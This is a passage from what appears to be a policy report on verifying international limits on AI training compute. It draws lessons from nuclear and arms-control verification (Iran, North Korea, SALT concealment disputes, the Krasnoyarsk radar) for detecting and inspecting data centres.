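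Iran's centrifuges have since improved. By Iran Watch's figures, a hall the size of Fordow could do more than five times as much enrichment with Iran's newer machines as with the original type.

### Iran's suspected sites in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025. By November 2026, Iran had still not let IAEA inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

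Iran has declared one of the plants that most worry the IAEA, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It did so on 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli attack began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors in or shown them the design. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Such a declaration is hardly more useful to inspectors than none, so a list of data centres would need to give an address for each, and inspectors would need to visit soon after.

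Pickaxe Mountain, about a mile from Natanz, has two sets of tunnels. Iran said in 2020 that the newer set would hold a factory for assembling centrifuges. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) estimates that the halls in this set could also hold an enrichment plant. Iran has never explained the older set, which dates from 2007.

Outsiders have watched the mountain for years without learning which of these uses Iran intends. *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* (Rodgers, 2025) gives three possible explanations for the faster construction there since the bombing. Iran may be finishing the assembly factory, moving uranium metalworking into the mountain, or building a secret enrichment plant. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images could not settle the question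 and that IAEA inspectors should check on the ground, but Iran was keeping the inspectors out. According to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), they still had no access to the mountain as of November 2026, though Iran claimed that no nuclear work was taking place there.

Cook also reports on a new underground site near Behjatabad, about 62 km from both Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Visible construction began in December 2025. By 24 November 2026, satellite images showed at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that published the images, said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site could be a missile base because its location and tunnel entrances are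 like those of existing bases, but said it was too early to tell.

The purpose of the Behjatabad site is unknown. Its position between two nuclear sites is weak evidence that it is nuclear, since Iran also puts missiles under mountains, and either kind of base would have guards and tunnels. Analysts found the site within a year of the first visible work, but without an inspection they may need much longer to learn what it is for.

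### North Korea: a plant inside a watched complex

North Korea expelled its last inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010, it invited Siegfried Hecker, an American scientist and former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to its Yongbyon complex. In a building previously used to make reactor fuel, his hosts showed him a modern hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges.

Yongbyon was the most closely watched nuclear site in North Korea. Satellites could see the building, but the centrifuges inside gave few outward signs. The North Koreans said they had started construction only in April 2009. Many analysts thought the work had gone too quickly for a first attempt and suspected that North Korea had already built centrifuges at another site.

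In 2018, researchers publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. Some specialists doubted that it was one, because from above it could equally have been a factory for centrifuge parts. The IAEA now treats it as an enrichment site. In September 2026, the agency reported that North Korea had started operating an expanded annex at Kangson and built another plant at Yongbyon. The new plant could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

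North Korea is also extending the original Yongbyon plant. Work began in mid-September 2026 and the exterior was complete by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Private analysts at the news service NK Pro reported the work in September, two months before the IAEA confirmed it (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026).

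These reports make remote monitoring look more capable than it is. Analysts already knew where to look at Yongbyon, and the IAEA's September findings drew partly on photographs that North Korean state media had published. North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now publicises its nuclear programme. A country that hid chips while still belonging to an agreement would not publish such photographs.

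### What a data centre reveals at each size

Data centres are easier to find than centrifuge plants in one respect, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat that the building has to get rid of. Cooling equipment is therefore the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who examined how this signature weakens as the number of chips falls. The training times below again assume an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed.

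| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 800 years |

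A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to overlook, but analysts could still misidentify it. American analysts saw Iraq's Tarmiya site, whose substation could have powered about 175,000 H100s, and misjudged what it was for.

A site with 10,000 chips needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, but it also needs tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside it. Cooling towers are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. Electricity records are less distinctive. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill, a cryptocurrency mine or one of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide. The two kinds of evidence work best together, since few small buildings with large cooling equipment will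 also draw that much power steadily.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same type of chiller as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Millions of businesses draw a similar amount of power.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. This figure comes from one test of a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the only four smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the true limit could be a third of the quoted one. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be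 able to find smaller sites than open research can.

False alarms could matter as much as missed sites. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would leave inspectors with about 6,000 buildings to rule out.

The table implies that satellites could help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. To break it within a year, a cheat would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents, well within the range that satellites can detect. Satellites would be of almost no use in enforcing Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a single container of chips could exceed it in less than ten months.

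### If the owner is hiding it

All these estimates are for buildings that nobody has tried to disguise. If a state conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding the upper end of that range would be difficult. They say this judgement is highly uncertain and that researchers have barely studied the question.

Most of the alternatives to satellites need the host country's help. Aircraft need permission to fly over, and electricity records are useful only if the utilities are honest and the site draws its power from the grid. Instruments that pick up noise and vibration have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country. Listening to internet traffic would add little, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre.

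Fordow is a useful comparison for an underground data centre. Its centrifuges needed about 3,000 square metres, roughly 1.5 times the area of a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Iran Watch estimates that a plant with 1,000 centrifuges would fit in the area of two and a half basketball courts. Judging by floor area, chips are at least as easy to hide as centrifuges.

Data centres are harder to hide than centrifuge plants because they use more power and release more heat. Centrifuges use far less electricity than chips filling the same floor space. A 10-megawatt data centre has to release that much heat continuously, even if it is built inside a mountain. Cooling equipment can also show whether a known site is running. After the 2025 bombing, Iran scattered at least 19 chillers around the Natanz complex, probably to protect them from another attack. Albright and colleagues took this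 as a sign that the plant was idle.

This advantage will shrink as chips improve, much as newer centrifuges made a hall of Fordow's size more productive. Newer AI chips do more work per watt than the H100, so a 10-megawatt site will be able to hold more H100-equivalents over time. Parties to an agreement that relied on satellites would have to keep checking how much computing power could fit into the smallest site detectable by satellite.

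### How far Iraq's lesson applies to chips

Inspecting only declared sites would fail for chips as it did for uranium. Tuwaitha and Yongbyon also show that undeclared work may be very close to declared work, sometimes in the next building. Inspectors at a declared data centre should therefore be able to enter every building on the site, including those the owner lists as offices or warehouses.

But Iraq could produce nuclear material that appeared in nobody's accounts, because it extracted some of its uranium from its own phosphate ore and built the separators from parts that no government controlled. No state can do the same with advanced AI chips at present. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for them is infeasible and will probably remain so for some years. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the existing factories, a cheating state could hide only the chips it had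 set aside before the agreement. A regime that checked only declared sites and factories would still have a serious gap, but a smaller one than the IAEA had in 1991.

That reassurance depends on inspectors counting the right equipment, and Iraq's example is most troubling on this point. Experts had decided in advance which machines a bomb programme would need, and Iraq used others. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips. They leave open whether consumer graphics chips could be used to break an agreement, and they note that better methods for training over slow connections would let a developer spread a run across many small sites. If either became practical, inspectors could account for every chip on their list while the forbidden run took place on hardware that nobody was tracking. Inspectors would need a standing technical group to test such alternatives, and the power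 to add new kinds of equipment to the list without renegotiating the treaty.

Inspectors will have to use sales records, informants and visits to find sites too small for satellites to pick out. The IAEA's experience suggests that a right to visit undeclared sites achieves little if inspectors don't use it. The agency had that right throughout the 1980s but didn't try to use it at an undeclared site until its confrontation with North Korea in 1993. An AI inspectorate could keep each request from becoming a crisis by visiting a few undeclared buildings in every member country each year, some chosen at random.

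## Watching from space when the other side hides: Soviet practice under SALT

Satellites can find a large, undisguised data centre, but researchers know much less about finding one that its owner is trying to hide. In 1972, American and Soviet negotiators had the same worry about hidden missile silos, so they agreed on rules about what each side could hide from the other's satellites. Declassified American records show how those rules worked over the next decade.

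### The bargain of 1972

SALT I consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building more silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972.

Negotiators limited silos partly because satellites could see them. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled SALT complaints for the United States, explains this in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of a secret hearing. In 1964 the Soviets rejected an American proposal to freeze missiles, objecting to the inspections it would need. Around 1966, American planners switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could count without inspections.

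The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I* reprints the promises that protected this arrangement. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and other national technical means, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". But the concealment ban "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof, for example, could keep doing so.

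The words "deliberate" and "impede" were very open to dispute. The two governments therefore created the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met privately in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Its delegates could discuss ambiguous situations as well as suspected violations, so a government could ask about unusual activity without accusing the other side of a violation.

### Nets, shelters and complaints

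The Soviet armed forces were interested in hiding from satellites. The CIA's *The Concealment of Air Defense Sites from Satellite Reconnaissance* (1974) passed on an article from a secret Soviet military journal that discussed camouflage and deception and recommended a single camouflage system for all branches of the armed forces. SALT I did not limit ordinary air defences, so the article is evidence of a general military habit but little evidence of cheating.

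More direct evidence comes from a State Department compliance report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing. During 1974, the Soviets substantially increased their concealment of work on strategic weapons. None of this concealment stopped the United States from verifying the agreements, but American officials feared that it would if it kept growing, and they complained. In early 1975, analysts concluded that the concealment was no longer growing.

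The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) credits the U.S. complaint with halting the growth in Soviet concealment. The dates make this less certain, because the United States first raised compliance questions in the Standing Consultative Commission in early 1975, about when analysts saw the change. The Soviets also kept much of their existing concealment, and the committee expected nearly all of it to continue.

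The State Department did not disclose what the Soviets concealed in 1974 or how, so its report does not show whether they used decoys or timed work to avoid passing satellites.

In early 1977, a large net appeared over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. SALT I barred significant increases in the size of silos, and the net hid work that might have enlarged this one. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied to the net, but later took the net down.

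The United States also covered its silos. From 1973, crews modernising Minuteman missile silos worked under prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres, which kept out the weather. Between four and twelve were in use at a time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment. The United States denied it, but cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

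The two sides then agreed in the SALT II treaty not to cover silos with any shelter that impeded verification. This rule was easier to apply than the original ban because neither side had to prove why the other had put up a shelter.

### Violations and accusations

Many Americans believed the Soviets were cheating on a large scale. Former defense secretary Melvin Laird made this charge in *Reader's Digest*. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance disagreed in a February 1978 report to the Senate. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press account from the time, he concluded that the Soviets had fully exploited the loopholes in SALT I but had committed no clear-cut violation.

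Graybeal told the senators that Laird had stretched the facts. He knew of one clear breach, and it involved no concealment. When a new missile submarine went to sea, the Soviets had four months to dismantle the older launchers it replaced. In early 1976 they were late dismantling 41 launchers. They admitted this before the United States could raise it, and eventually caught up.

Other charges had innocent explanations. In 1975, American analysts investigated signs that the Soviets had blinded US satellites with something like a laser. They traced the incidents to large fires at breaks in natural gas pipelines.

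The State Department wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a reason to play down Soviet misconduct. But Graybeal, who had left government by then and spoke only for himself, gave much the same assessment.

The accusations of the 1980s are harder to judge. Gertz (1986) described a US government report that accused the Soviets of concealing two test silos and a garage for a mobile launcher at Plesetsk, a missile range in northern Russia. Soviet officials had said in 1984 that their forces had strict orders not to hide missiles or launchers. By then the United States was making less use of the Commission. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed it between 1981 and 1985, and that public allegations of cheating made useful discussion there more difficult.

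### Coded missile tests

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The United States intercepted these signals at listening posts and used them to track improvements in Soviet missiles. When the Soviets encrypted some of the data, they hid information that photographs could not provide.

SALT I did not mention telemetry. The State Department held that encrypting it would break the agreement only if this impeded verification, and that so far it had not. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, another press report from the period, says the Soviets encrypted telemetry from a test of their heaviest missile, the SS-18, in December 1978, during talks on SALT II. It also says the United States had raised encryption in the Commission, but the State Department's list of American complaints there does not include encryption.

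SALT II, signed in June 1979 but never ratified, barred each side from deliberately withholding telemetry when this impeded verification. It did not specify which measurements verification required. Graybeal approved of this vagueness because a precise list would have shown the Soviets which signals the Americans could read and needed. But the two sides therefore had no agreed list to consult in a dispute, and by 1986 Washington was accusing Moscow of encrypting data that the treaty required it to leave readable.

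The first START treaty, signed in 1991, largely removed this problem. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from its missile tests and hand over recordings afterwards. The treaty banned encryption, with limited exceptions. Neither government had to reveal what it could intercept, because both were entitled to the data.

### Why silos were hard to hide

A declassified photographic survey, the CIA's *SAL-Related Activities Summary Report* (1980), shows how well analysts could count silos from satellite images. Over a few months in 1980, they saw 1,196 of the 1,398 Soviet silos at least once, or 86 percent, even though no satellite that returned high-resolution film was operating at the time. Coverage was uneven, with all 90 silos seen at one base and only 37 of 90 at another. But silos don't move, so analysts could look again in the next period.

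The survey also records that the Soviets used canvas or netting to cover the paved areas around 30 silos at a base near Perm, but left the silo doors visible. At Aleysk, in southern Siberia, nets covered antennas, silo doors or both at one group of silos. Analysts still counted every silo at both bases. The nets hid some of the activity around the silos but made these groups stand out from the rest.

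Slow construction also helped verification. The missile defence system around Moscow took seven to nine years to build, so satellites had many chances to photograph it uncovered. Hiding such a project from the start would also have harmed it. Graybeal expected cheating to delay a weapons programme, raise its cost and make the weapons less reliable, since engineers could not test them properly.

SALT II's counting rules were designed for evidence gathered from space. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged that the United States could monitor most of the treaty's numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence, as long as Soviet practices stayed the same. Limits on the quality of weapons were far harder to monitor, and the committee had low confidence in monitoring some provisions.

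The Americans sometimes needed Soviet help even to count launchers. In 1975, American intelligence expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the level that required them to retire older missiles. The Soviets reported 23, and the Americans checked and found that the Soviet figure was right.

All this evidence concerns things that analysts eventually saw. Everard quotes the American arms control specialist Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

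### Counting data centres today

Private researchers now do for data centres some of what government analysts did for silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what they look for in commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The data hall is usually the largest building on the site, with rows of backup generators, cooling equipment and often an electrical substation close by. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Images can cost as little as $15 per square kilometre, and researchers have already used them to find gaps between what companies announced and what they had built at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates.

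Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, applies these methods to a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, where land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch dated each building's opening partly from the fans in its cooling towers. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside also suggested that buildings were in use. Epoch did not count the northern part of the site as an AI facility because it had too little cooling.

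| Building | Opening date | Site total, H100-equivalents | Site total, power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| 4 | May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| 5 | August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| 2 | December 2026 (forecast) | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| 6 | February 2028 (forecast) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Only part of this comes from photographs. Epoch estimated power from the cooling equipment but needed company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips to convert that power into computing capacity. For Building 6, it started from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and assumed that about 76 percent of the space would be filled, the reported average for data centres in the area.

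The amount of compute a given power supply can support depends heavily on the chips. At roughly one kilowatt each, 170 megawatts could run 170,000 H100s, twice Epoch's estimate for the Huawei chips at Horinger. The site as Epoch describes it would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while the same buildings full of H100s would need less than six months. An analyst with only the photographs could not tell which chips were inside.

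Horinger was also an easy test, because nobody was hiding it. Its construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when Building 2 passed its completion checks. A state hiding a site would publish nothing and would know what to cover, since Epoch and the Federation of American Scientists both publish their methods. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American satellites one of the best deterrents to cheating. Governments could preserve some of that uncertainty by keeping their own methods secret.

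Verifiers of AI compute limits could also borrow an idea from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. It recommended telling outside experts roughly what the Soviets knew about American monitoring and asking them to work out how to cheat. Analysts could then look for early signs of those plans.

### What a ban on concealment would have to cover

For data centres, a ban on concealment would have to keep cooling equipment, generators and substations visible to satellites, as well as the construction site before the roof goes on. SALT I's exemption for current practices would be a serious weakness here, because an operator could hide most of the useful evidence without departing from normal practice. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, that substations in hot countries may have their own buildings, and that some sites draw power from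 plants elsewhere.

The later rule on silo shelters is a better model. The parties could list the equipment that must stay visible and forbid covering it for any reason. If an operator needed to keep some of it indoors, inspectors could visit instead. The agreement would also have to say whether anyone may build a data centre underground.

Such a ban would help even when inspectors could not see under a cover. The United States could object to the net at the test range without proving that the silo beneath it had grown. Similarly, an unexplained cover over cooling equipment would be grounds for a complaint even if no one had yet counted the chips.

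START's telemetry rules are also more useful than SALT II's. Data centres encrypt their traffic to protect customers, so a general ban on encryption would be unreasonable. The parties could instead list the records that each site must hand over, such as readings from agreed power meters.

The ban on interference would need updating as well. In 1972 it protected satellites that belonged to the two governments. Much of the current work on data centres relies on images from companies such as Airbus and Planet Labs, which a government could press to withhold them. An AI agreement should specify which systems count as national technical means, which SALT II did not do, and should include commercial satellites if the parties intend to rely on them.

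There is less precedent for either ban in an agreement with many members. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. All seven bans on concealment and all ten bans on interference that they counted were in treaties between two parties. A deal between the United States and China could therefore follow a well-tested precedent. A wider agreement has at least one precedent outside that count, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, in which 22 states accepted both bans. But members without capable satellites would have to let others watch them and trust what those others reported, so they might ask for shared images in return.

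### What the count leaves out

Limits on visible objects can also miss what matters inside them. During SALT I, American negotiators wanted to cap the size of new Soviet missiles. When the Soviets refused, the Americans settled for a limit on the size of silos and announced their own definition of a heavy missile, which the Soviets did not accept. The Soviets then fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos without breaking any rule they had agreed to.

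As chips become more efficient, a limit on the size or power use of data centres would have the same flaw. A declassified paper from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, similarly warned that the features the SALT agreements protected from concealment were a shrinking share of those that affected strategic stability.

Satellites are even less help in determining what the chips are doing, because a data centre needs power and cooling whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In 1973, the United States spotted new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have been illegal if they held missiles. The Soviets said they were underground control posts for launching missiles from other silos. This was true, but the Americans did not close the matter until early 1977, after further discussion and intelligence. In that time, a site with Horinger's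 present capacity could finish three or four runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The dispute over the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar took even longer to settle.

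## Testing a civilian explanation: the Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviets told the truth about their underground control posts, but in 1983 they gave a false account of a much larger structure, the radar near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. Within months the United States was almost certain the account was false, because a radar's shape and position reveal much of what it can do.

### The rule about radars

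The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defences. Such a defence needed large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them, and each radar took years to build. The negotiators therefore limited radars as well as interceptors, so that if one country started on a nationwide defence, the other would have time to respond.

Both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of an attack, and a warning radar could help to run a missile defence. Article VI of the treaty therefore required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar in that position can detect approaching missiles but covers almost none of the country behind it, so it is poorly placed to direct a missile defence there, and it is also easier to attack.

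A statement attached to the treaty made an exception for large radars that tracked objects in space or helped to verify arms control agreements. These could stand anywhere and face in any direction. The exception depended on a radar's purpose, but the statement did not list any features that would identify that purpose.

In mid-1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk and about 740 km from the nearest border. It faced north-east, across Siberia. When the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn, the Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

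President Reagan's first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance concluded in January 1984 that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration later dropped that qualifier.

### Checking the Soviet explanation

The inland site did not disprove the Soviet explanation, since a space-tracking radar could lawfully stand there. The direction the radar faced was stronger evidence, because a phased-array radar steers its beam electronically but only within the sector its building faces. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, puts that sector at about 110 degrees for this type. The Soviets would have needed another building to look outside it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, a 1985 analysis, judged the direction ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not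 very useful for tracking satellites.

The tilt of the antennas also suggested that the radar was for early warning. It suited detecting objects as they came over the horizon, where a distant missile first appears, and is typical of early-warning radars.

The layout also matched that of known early-warning radars. Podvig describes these radars as having a transmitter of about 30 by 40 metres and a receiver about 80 metres square, in separate buildings 0.5 to 1.5 km apart. The Soviets had eight other new early-warning radars of similar design in operation or under construction. The resemblance would have been weaker evidence a generation earlier, because the first Soviet early-warning radars were modified space-surveillance radars, and Western analysts called both kinds "Hen House".

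The radar's frequency was little help in testing the Soviet claim that it was for space surveillance, because radars of its type and the older space-surveillance radars both used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres. Frequency was better evidence against some Americans' suspicion that the radar would direct interceptors in a nuclear war. Radars built for that job use frequencies more than ten times higher, which give more precise tracks.

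The Soviet explanation was also partly true. Under Soviet plans from 1972, early-warning radars were also to track objects in space, and Podvig is certain that this one would have done so. But it was still an early-warning radar, and having a second use did not exempt it from the treaty's limits on such radars.

### Why the Soviets built it there

Soviet papers that later became public confirm the radar's purpose. In an internal note, Katayev (1986), a Central Committee official, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into Soviet territory. The antenna faced that way to cover the north-east, from which missiles might come. Katayev also recorded that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for space.

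The Soviets probably chose the site near transport to save money. A CIA report reached that conclusion in June 1986, and Hoffman (2010) considers the report accurate in *The Glasnost tours*, an account based on the Soviet papers. A lawful radar covering the same gap would have had to be in north-eastern Siberia, far from major transport routes, and two might have been needed.

According to Podvig, the radar was part of a programme that the Soviet government approved in September 1979, and the government hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-surveillance radar. So the planners seem to have chosen a cheap site first and relied on the treaty's exception for such radars to excuse it.

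### How much the radar mattered

Americans who considered the radar illegal disagreed about how dangerous it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported in 1985 that US officials saw it as the most flagrant and threatening Soviet treaty violation of the past decade. The Pentagon feared it was an early step towards a nationwide missile defence, because radars would be the part of such a system that took longest to build.

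The CIA was less sure. Gordon (1986) reports in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that one CIA official told Congress the radar could pass tracking data to a missile defence, but that this did not mean the Soviets intended to build one. Robert Gates, then the agency's head of analysis, added that such radars were large, fixed and vulnerable to direct attack, and that nuclear explosions might blind them. His analysts disagreed about whether the radar would suit a missile defence.

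Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, had already argued that the radar looked like an isolated case that the two sides could settle by negotiation. Its value was modest even for early warning. In Podvig's view, the only American missiles that could exploit the gap in Soviet radar coverage were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were not accurate or powerful enough for a disarming first strike.

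The sceptics had the stronger argument, because the radar's location made it illegal but did not make it suitable for directing a battle. But the treaty limited radars to guarantee each side several years' warning. One illegal radar shortened that warning only a little, while several could have removed most of it, so the United States had good reason to object before it could prove that the radar was part of a larger plan.

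### From denial to demolition

In September 1987, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought three members of Congress, their staff, American experts and journalists to the site. The visitors freely took more than 1,000 photographs. The buildings were empty shells, years from operation. They had ordinary windows on most floors, relied on outside power, and had no protection against nuclear blast.

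These details made it very unlikely that the radar was meant to manage a nuclear battle, but they added little about whether it tracked satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* observed soon afterwards that Americans had known for some time that it was the wrong kind of radar for tracking satellites.

The Soviets now tried to get something in return for giving up the radar. In October 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to suspend construction for a year, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted on dismantlement. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a translated memo that six senior Soviet officials signed that November, sets out what the Soviets might ask for. One option was to trade the radar against two American ones. As a last resort, the Soviets would dismantle the radar's equipment if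 both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

Over the next two years, the Soviets also proposed turning the site into an international space research centre. The Americans had some sympathy for them over the cost. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* described it as most plausible that the Soviets would dismantle the radar and salvage part of their investment for other uses.

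In September 1989, Moscow agreed to remove the radar without conditions. The following month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the station was an open violation of the treaty. He claimed that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

Hoffman finds this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The memo dismisses only the "other" American accusations as untrue, though it never states outright that the radar was illegal. Together with Katayev's note, the memo suggests that Soviet officials kept defending the radar for nearly three years after their own staff told them the Americans were right.

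By February 1990, a large crane had reached the site but demolition had not begun. Podvig lists the radar as dismantled after 1989. In 2017, long after the ABM Treaty had lapsed, Russia put a new early-warning radar into service at nearby Yeniseysk.

### Two American radars

The American radars in the proposed trade were at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England. The United States had early-warning radars at both places before 1972, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with large phased-array radars. The Soviets objected that these were new early-warning radars beyond the edge of American territory. The United States answered that it was modernising old radars, which the treaty did not forbid.

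Several of the treaty's American negotiators thought the Soviet objections to the radars at Thule and Fylingdales had some merit. John Rhinelander, the delegation's former legal adviser, rated Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale where 100 was the clearest possible violation, but Sidney Graybeal defended both radars.

The dispute was over whether a replacement counted as a new radar, not over what these radars were for, and no photograph or inspection could settle it. The same issue would come up constantly with data centres, because owners replace their chips every few years. An agreement that exempted existing sites would have to specify how much new equipment an owner could install before the exemption ended.

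### Testing what a data centre is for

The Soviet explanation failed because the radar's outward form revealed its function. Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, so if a state said that a large data centre ran weather models or sold commercial computing services, inspectors would need other evidence, most of it from inside the data centre.

| Evidence | Visible to an outsider | Needs access or private records |
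|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Very little | Labels on the chips, suppliers' sales records |
| Network | Almost nothing | Cables and switches, purchase records |
| Staff | Job advertisements, cars outside | Staff lists, interviews |
| Power | Approximate capacity, whether the site is running | Detailed meter readings |
| Customers | Advertised services, published forecasts | Contracts, bills, accounts |
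| Workload records | Nothing | Logs of each job |

An outsider can at least compare the site's size with its stated purpose. Weather services in other countries could say how much computing their forecasts need, much as UNSCOM used hospital records to estimate how much growth media Iraq could plausibly use. A weather centre many times larger than any other would need an explanation. The comparison is much weaker for commercial services, because a cloud company can always say that it is building for future customers.

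Chip type could expose some false claims. Conventional weather models need very precise arithmetic, and some newer AI chips give up most of that precision to do AI work faster, so a hall full of them would be an odd choice for running such a model. But the H100 can do both kinds of work, and weather services now use AI models too, so the chips alone would rarely show whether a claim is true.

The network is more informative. Chips in a large training run must exchange results many times a minute, so developers connect thousands of them with very fast links. Answering customers' questions usually requires such links only within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model. If a site supposedly serves only chatbot users but has fast links between all its chips, inspectors should ask why its owner paid for them. The owner may have a good answer, since cloud companies also rent large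 clusters to developers for lawful training.

Power use can help to distinguish kinds of computing work. A training run can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, with their power use rising and falling together. Customer demand usually peaks during the day, and weather centres run their main forecasts at fixed hours. These patterns are harder to tell apart when a site does several kinds of work. They are also becoming less distinct because developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing its successes. Generating those attempts uses power in much the same way as serving customers.

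Interviews with staff and customers can expose a false story that an inspection of the machines could miss. A real weather centre employs meteorologists and publishes forecasts, and a real cloud company has customers who can confirm what they bought. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing staff to look for inconsistencies, but they note that this depends on how well accomplices can lie. Some customers, such as armed forces, would refuse to discuss their work, and their refusal would not be evidence of a forbidden training run.

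Workload records are the most direct evidence, but the operator can falsify them, so inspectors would need tools to check them from inside. For example, Baker and colleagues propose adding up the computing in the declared jobs and comparing it with the total that the site's power use implies. A shortfall would suggest undeclared work, much like a gap in a nuclear material balance. They say researchers still have to work out how to estimate the power a given job should use. They consider satellite images, which supplied most of the evidence at Krasnoyarsk, only a supplement to such methods.

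### When an honest site changes its use

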